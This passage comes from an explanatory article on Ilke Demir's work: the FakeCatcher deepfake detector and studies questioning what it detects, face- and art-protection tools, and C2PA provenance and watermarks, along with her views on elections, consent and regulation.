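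Demir's team had disclosed this. They wrote that some of what a doctor would remove as noise "contains valuable information in terms of fake content", and they deliberately skipped some of the usual cleaning steps to keep it. FakeCatcher therefore always detected both the pulse and the generator's noise. The finding doesn't make its scores wrong, but it weakens Intel's explanation of them. Intel said that other detectors looked for what was wrong with a video, while FakeCatcher looked for blood flow as a sign of what was real, but in this test the frequencies outside the heart-rate range contributed more to detection than those within it.

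The Fraunhofer study also does not rule out that FakeCatcher could work on fakes with an inherited pulse. Seibold and colleagues measured one heart rate for the whole face, while FakeCatcher compares 32 patches. A face swap could have a believable average pulse but the wrong pattern across the skin. Seibold and colleagues do not appear to have run FakeCatcher on their deepfakes, so it is not known how many it would have caught.

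The researchers' own follow-up is consistent with this. They trained a network on maps of local blood flow, and it reached an AUROC of 87.4%. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real video, so guessing would score 50%. The result is preliminary and comes from a subset of their data. Co-author Peter Eisert told BBC Science Focus that blood reaches different parts of the face with a small time lag, which the team can detect in genuine footage. Demir does not appear to have published a reply to the study.

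Tests in 2026 were less favourable to the idea. In *PulseGuard*, Harraq and Aldwairi (2026) looked at talking-face fakes, which animate a single photograph to match a voice recording. A pulse detector ought to do best on these because there is no driver video from which a pulse could carry over. Harraq and Aldwairi tested DeepFakesON-Phys, a detector of FakeCatcher's generation, on fakes from seven newer generators. Its makers had reported an AUROC of 99.9% on Celeb-DF, but here it fell to 57.6%, and on three of the seven generators it did no better than guessing. Harraq and Aldwairi suggested that this was because its makers had trained it only on face swaps and its face-finding software worked poorly when heads were turned away from the camera. Their own detector reached 82.6%, but they did not claim that it was responding to a heartbeat.

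In *Pulse or Provenance?*, Harraq then examined what such detectors respond to. A simple colour trace identified talking-face fakes almost perfectly, while a modern program designed to extract the pulse did clearly worse, although one would expect it to do better if the pulse were the clue. Most of the useful signal lay above the heart-rate range, as it had in the FakeCatcher paper, and adding an artificial pulse to the fakes' traces barely changed the results. Harraq hypothesises that the detectors respond to flicker, which occurs because a generator that draws each frame from the same still picture has nothing to keep its small colour errors steady from one frame to the next.

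After training on an expanded version of Celeb-DF, the same detectors labelled over 99% of the real videos in FaceForensics++ as fake. They had mostly learned to recognise the real videos in their training collection and to label everything else as fake.

Harraq did not test FakeCatcher, and its published results can't rule out a milder form of the problem. When Ciftci and colleagues trained it on Celeb-DF and tested it on FaceForensics++, it scored 83.10%. If the test kept FaceForensics++'s ratio of four fakes to each real video, labeling every video fake would have scored 80%. Ciftci and colleagues did not report how many of the real videos FakeCatcher labeled correctly.

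### Demir on the arms race

Eisert told BBC Science Focus that falling behind better deepfakes is "the fate of all deepfake detectors", and that he would rather see more work on proving that a video is unaltered. Demir was more hopeful, describing the pulse in ITPro's *How Intel's FakeCatcher hopes to eradicate real-time deepfakes* as a subtle signal that is correlated all over the face and so "almost impossible to replicate".

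She acknowledged some limits. Accuracy dropped on compressed videos if the training set had none, though adding some restored it to about its original level. Constantly changing light remained a problem because it makes skin colours hard to measure. But a face-smoothing filter should not fool the detector, since it affects the whole face in the same way and leaves the patches of a real face correlated.

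Demir gave two reasons why a generator would struggle to learn a convincing pulse. The first was that a forger can't directly use FakeCatcher's pulse extraction to train a generator. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from a score for the network's output to find how each of the network's settings should change to improve the score. Every calculation on the way to the score must be differentiable, so that the effect of a tiny change can be traced through it, and the extraction isn't. The second reason was a lack of data. A forger could instead train another network to imitate the extraction, but Demir said that this would take a very large collection of pulse recordings, and the existing ones covered only 30 or 40 people. *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* uses two collections that are still about that size, with 39 and 42 people.

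Both obstacles apply to a generator that has to create a pulse, but not to a face swap that copies one from its driving video. According to the Fraunhofer paper, Demir's own collaborators Ciftci and Yin had already published a method in 2019 for generating faces that include a pulse signal.

In the FakeCatcher paper, Demir and her co-authors were more guarded about how long their method would last. They proposed a "BioGAN", a generator trained against an extra network that would penalise it for losing the biological signals. They wrote that a working BioGAN would put "an expiration date on this work". Building one would require a differentiable version of their signal processing, which they did not expect to be straightforward.

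## Consent tools, provenance and disclosure rules, 2022 to 2026

A detector can examine a video only after someone has made it. From 2022, Demir also worked on tools that people could use beforehand to keep their faces out of other people's photos or their paintings out of image generators. Umur Çiftçi, her main collaborator on FakeCatcher, worked on both kinds of tool.

### My Face My Choice

On most social networks, people can remove a tag with their name from a photo, but their face stays in the picture. Çiftçi, Yuksek and Demir (2022), in *My Face My Choice*, designed a hypothetical photo-sharing network that controls access to each face separately. It replaces the face of anyone who hasn't given permission with the face of a person who doesn't exist, keeping the pose and expression.

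The paper offers three ways of giving permission. Suppose Ana uploads a party photo that also shows her friend Ben and a stranger, Carla.

Under "disclosure by proxy", Ana decides for everyone. Her phone replaces every face she does not choose to show and then discards the original, so the platform never holds Carla's real face and cannot leak it. Ben and Carla have to trust Ana to respect their wishes.

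Under "disclosure by explicit authorization", Ana can tag Ben, but the network shows his real face only once he agrees. Carla, who has no account, stays disguised. Because Ben may change his mind, the network must permanently keep a copy of every real face, including Carla's.

Under "access rule based disclosure", Ben sets rules about who may see his real face. His friends see it, and other people see a deepfake when they open the same photo. This gives him the finest control but requires more storage and computing.

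To choose a replacement, the software converts each face into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that a recognition network computes so that two photos of the same person get similar lists. It then measures the distance from the original face to each face of similar age and gender in a stock of 10,000 computer-generated faces. The furthest face would be the least recognisable, but the researchers wanted each person to get a different disguise in each photo, so the software picks at random from the faces within one standard deviation of the largest distance. If the largest distance is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, it picks from the faces more than 1.4 away.

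A program called SimSwap puts the new face into the photo. The classic autoencoder would not work here, because it needs many pictures of each person and the system would have to store the identities it is meant to protect.

The team disguised 1,282 faces in 193 party photos and tested whether seven face-recognition programs still matched each face to the original. The programs matched 39% of the faces on average, ranging from 16% for one program to 55% for two others. With another common measure of distance between embeddings, the average rose to 49%.

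Most of these matches seem to come from the swap itself. The programs matched the original face to the chosen replacement only 2% of the time, so the method of choosing replacements worked well. They matched it to the finished deepfake much more often, which suggests that SimSwap preserves much of the original face.

Demir has described the results more generously. In Pondering AI's *Generative AI*, an interview from early 2023, she called it "quantifiably guaranteed that you won't be recognized", then said recognition failed 65% of the time. When the host, Kimberly Nevala, said this left many people recognisable, Demir replied that the aim was to flood recognition systems with too many false faces for them to single out the right one. The paper reports no test of this. The 65% figure also comes from always using the furthest face, whereas flooding depends on choosing faces at random, which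 gave 61%.

Çiftçi and colleagues acknowledged other limitations. A disguise fails if an undisguised copy of the photo is online elsewhere, or if something else in the picture, such as a name badge, identifies the person. The software can miss small faces and faces turned to the side. The scheme also assumes that social networks want to take part.

### My Art My Choice

A diffusion model given a painting can produce new pictures with the same style or content. *My Art My Choice* (Rhodes, Bhagat and colleagues, 2023), which Demir co-wrote, describes a tool for artists that makes small changes to a painting before its owner publishes it. The changes are meant to turn the model's output into noise.

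The tool is a neural network that adds a change *δ* to the pixels of an image *I*. It is designed to maximise ‖*M*(*I* + *δ*) − *M*(*I*)‖, where *M* is a diffusion model's output with and without the protection, while keeping *δ* under a limit. During training, the researchers passed each protected image through a ready-made diffusion model. The score improved when the protected image looked like the original, and when the model's output resembled random noise and differed from the protected image in content and style. The researchers trained the network to improve this score and kept the diffusion model fixed.

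Glaze, an earlier tool, instead steers the model towards a different art style. An obviously ruined picture is no use to anyone, but Rhodes and colleagues argued that a copier who didn't know the artist's work well might still pass off a picture in the wrong style as being in the artist's.

Artists choose how strong the protection is. At 90%, the protected picture no longer looked like the original. At 80%, some features showed through, and at 50%, the picture was recognisable but the model's output was still very different.

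The table shows the average results on a scale of structural similarity, where 1 means identical.

| Collection | Original and protected image | Model's outputs from the two |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki Art | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Historic Art | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Art 201 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| FaceForensics++ | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The paintings kept most of their structure, while the outputs lost most of theirs. Scores were about the same when the researchers trained the tool on one art collection and tested it on another. The tool worked less well on faces, where the two outputs still had a lot in common, with a score of 0.73. That result is weak support for the paper's suggestion that the tool could protect celebrities from deepfakes.

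The paper calls the changes imperceptible, but the researchers did not ask artists or viewers whether they could see them. They also tested the protected pictures on an already trained model, so the scores don't show what would happen if a company trained a new model on them.

The protection also depends on an assumption by Rhodes and colleagues that the copier would not know about it. In their tests, a heavy blur brought the model's output closer to the original again, probably because the protective changes are in the finest detail of the picture. Strong compression instead made the output worse.

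Other researchers have since defeated similar tools. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that simple methods such as upscaling an image could get round tools with millions of downloads. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns the hidden pattern from public examples and removes it. The program recognised images protected by one well-known tool, NightShade, with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge.

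By 2026, copying protected art no longer required a special program. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image generators with a prompt such as "Denoise this image" and got past all six schemes they tested. None of these studies appears to have tested My Art My Choice, but it relies on the same kind of hidden change, and there is little reason to expect it to last longer. Artists are at a disadvantage because they can protect a picture only once, before they publish it, while someone who wants to copy it can save the file and wait for a better tool.

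### Provenance and C2PA

Demir made her fullest case for provenance in an Intel podcast released on 16 January 2023 (Cybersecurity Inside, 2023). She described detection as a short-term answer and provenance as the long-term one. She said a provenance record should state who made a piece of media, how and why, and whether they had consent. It should also list every later edit, who made it and whether they were allowed to.

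Demir argued that by the time someone watches a video, it is only possible to detect a fake and perhaps identify its generator. Editing software could sign a file earlier, when someone changes it, and a generator could mark its own output. Cameras could sign footage as they record it, but she doubted that all the world's manufacturers would agree to this.

She also wanted to protect people who make synthetic media honestly, such as artists and film studios. Even a perfect detector would label both a studio's licensed digital double and a fraudster's copy of the same actor as "fake". A record of who made each video and who consented could distinguish them.

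C2PA, the main standard for such records, began as an alliance of Adobe, Arm, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic. According to DigiCert (2026), which sells certificates for C2PA, the standard embeds a cryptographically signed record in the file. When a camera takes a picture, it computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture data. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the device and the time, then signs the record with a secret key. A certificate in the record names the signer and contains a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them.

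A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature. The hashes differ if someone has changed the picture, and the signature check fails if someone has changed the record. The software also checks that a trusted organisation issued the certificate, because otherwise a forger could sign with their own key. When an editor crops the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the first.

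A valid provenance record shows who vouches for a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is true. For example, a camera will sign a photo of a screen playing a deepfake. The World Privacy Forum similarly notes that C2PA is not built to look for signs of deepfakes or to check facts.

Demir's exact role in C2PA is unclear. Her biography at Oak Ridge National Laboratory credits her with "contributing to global standards through C2PA" but doesn't name a part of the standard. In her early 2023 interview with Pondering AI, she said her team was helping work out how to implement C2PA for generative AI.

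Camera makers have moved faster than Demir expected. Goldman (2025) reported that Google's Pixel 10 phones would support C2PA, and that C2PA's backers also included Amazon, OpenAI and Meta.

The main objection to C2PA is that its provenance records are easy to lose. Romero-Moreno writes in *The enforced technical mandate*, a 2026 law article, that a screenshot copies the picture without the record and that people who spread deepfakes often strip the record on purpose. A missing record doesn't prove that a file is fake, because many genuine files never had one. Intel concedes that not all media goes through certification, so other ways of checking it are still necessary.

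Demir does not appear to have answered this objection directly. She came closest in the January 2023 podcast, where she said the record should be part of the picture or sound itself, as a watermark is, so that no central authority is needed to authenticate it. Unlike a record attached to the file, a watermark in the pixels can survive a screenshot.

But watermarks also have problems. In an older episode of the podcast Your AI Injection, *Exploring Deepfake Detection and the Erosion of Social Trust with Ilke Demir*, Demir suggested a watermark that would vanish if anyone altered the video. An altered video would then look the same as one that never had a watermark. Watermarks meant to survive changes can fail too. Pleimling and colleagues removed several with ordinary image generators, and destroyed one, VINE, by cropping 0.7% of the image.

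Provenance can also compromise privacy, because a record of who filmed a protest could put that person in danger. Goldman reported on a study that raised privacy concerns about C2PA. In January 2023, Demir said that a camera-based system would still need some way to anonymise its data.

### Elections, consent and regulation

In the same podcast, Demir said she was particularly worried about elections, and gave an example from the war in Ukraine. A fake video had shown President Zelenskyy giving false information about the Russian invasion, and the platform acted only after users reported it. She said people in a war zone don't have time to look for signs that a video is fake. She wanted platforms to run a detector on every upload and show its confidence, such as 80%, beside the video.

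She also feared that people would stop believing genuine recordings, which she called "social erosion of trust". These two concerns conflict, because FakeCatcher's false positives would put warnings on some genuine recordings.

According to Intel's summary of the podcast, consent and intent separate responsible deepfakes from malicious ones. Demir's example was an actor in an augmented-reality series who could not travel to Intel Studios during the pandemic. He filmed himself at home, and the studio transferred his performance to a 3D capture it had made of him earlier. Speaking to Pondering AI, she praised a documentary whose director gave persecuted LGBTQ people new faces, which hid their identities but kept their expressions. In June 2023 she told the Egyptian Gazette about a third approach, which blends parts of several people's faces to avoid impersonating anyone.

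She discussed consent again in Pondering AI's *GAI Detection and Protection w/ Ilke Demir*, recorded a week after an Intel conference, probably in September 2023. Nevala asked about art that companies had already used for training. Demir said researchers were studying how to make models forget, but she had seen no working solution. Companies that promise to pay artists would also need to measure how much each work contributes to a model, and she hadn't seen a way to do that either.

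She proposed keeping ownership information attached throughout the process, so that a generated picture would reveal whose work it came from. This could work when someone uses one painting to guide the output. It is harder to see how the information would settle payment when a model has learned from millions of pictures, since a list of their owners would not show how much each had contributed.

Demir has said more about who should make regulations than about what they should require. She told the podcast host Thembi Duncan, in *What Makes Us Human in the Age of AI?*, that "uninformed people in power" kept her awake at night more than advances in AI did. She feared that leaders who saw only the dark side of AI would cut funding for responsible work. She also objected to police relying on face recognition without a person checking the match. The interview is undated, but it took place while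 Demir was still at Intel.

Demir expects developers to take responsibility for what they release. In early 2023 she told Pondering AI that nobody should publicly release a realistic generator of human bodies without asking who will use it and for what. She considers responsible design a requirement that has to be met from the start of a project and can't be added afterwards.

Demir does not appear to have called for laws that require watermarks or disclosure. In the older podcast with Your AI Injection, she hoped that legislation would at least slow the spread of deepfakes, but said she was no expert on the law. Nor does she seem to have taken a public position on the EU's AI Act, which includes duties to mark AI-generated content and disclose deepfakes. In June 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus package revised the Act's timetable and delayed its separate rules for high-risk systems to December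 2027, according to Romero-Moreno. Romero-Moreno argues for making C2PA provenance compulsory, whereas Demir has supported C2PA as an open standard.

### Cauth AI and fake satellite images

Demir had left Intel by early 2026 and was running Cauth AI. It is unclear from her Oak Ridge biography when she moved or what the company sells.

Her 2026 keynote for Oak Ridge, *Can You Still Trust the Eye in the Sky?*, was about satellite images, which she had also worked with for DeepGlobe. According to the abstract, anyone with a consumer graphics card can now fabricate a convincing satellite image, and fakes already circulate as war misinformation. Demir argues for a layered defence that combines forensic analysis of the image with protection embedded in it beforehand, including provenance tracking and watermarks.

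Her earlier detectors don't work on satellite images, which have no pulse or gaze to measure. Signing images at the source may be more practical for satellites than for ordinary cameras, since far fewer organisations operate satellites than make or use phones. But the signed record is lost when people share the images as screenshots on social media or in news reports. Unless a watermark has survived, forensic analysis is then the only check left.

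The abstract also lists unsolved problems for satellite images, including the public's limited understanding of geographic data and what Demir calls "multispectral complexity". Many satellites record infrared and other bands as well as visible light. A forger who fakes only the visible colours may leave contradictions in the other bands, but a detector designed for ordinary photos would not examine them.
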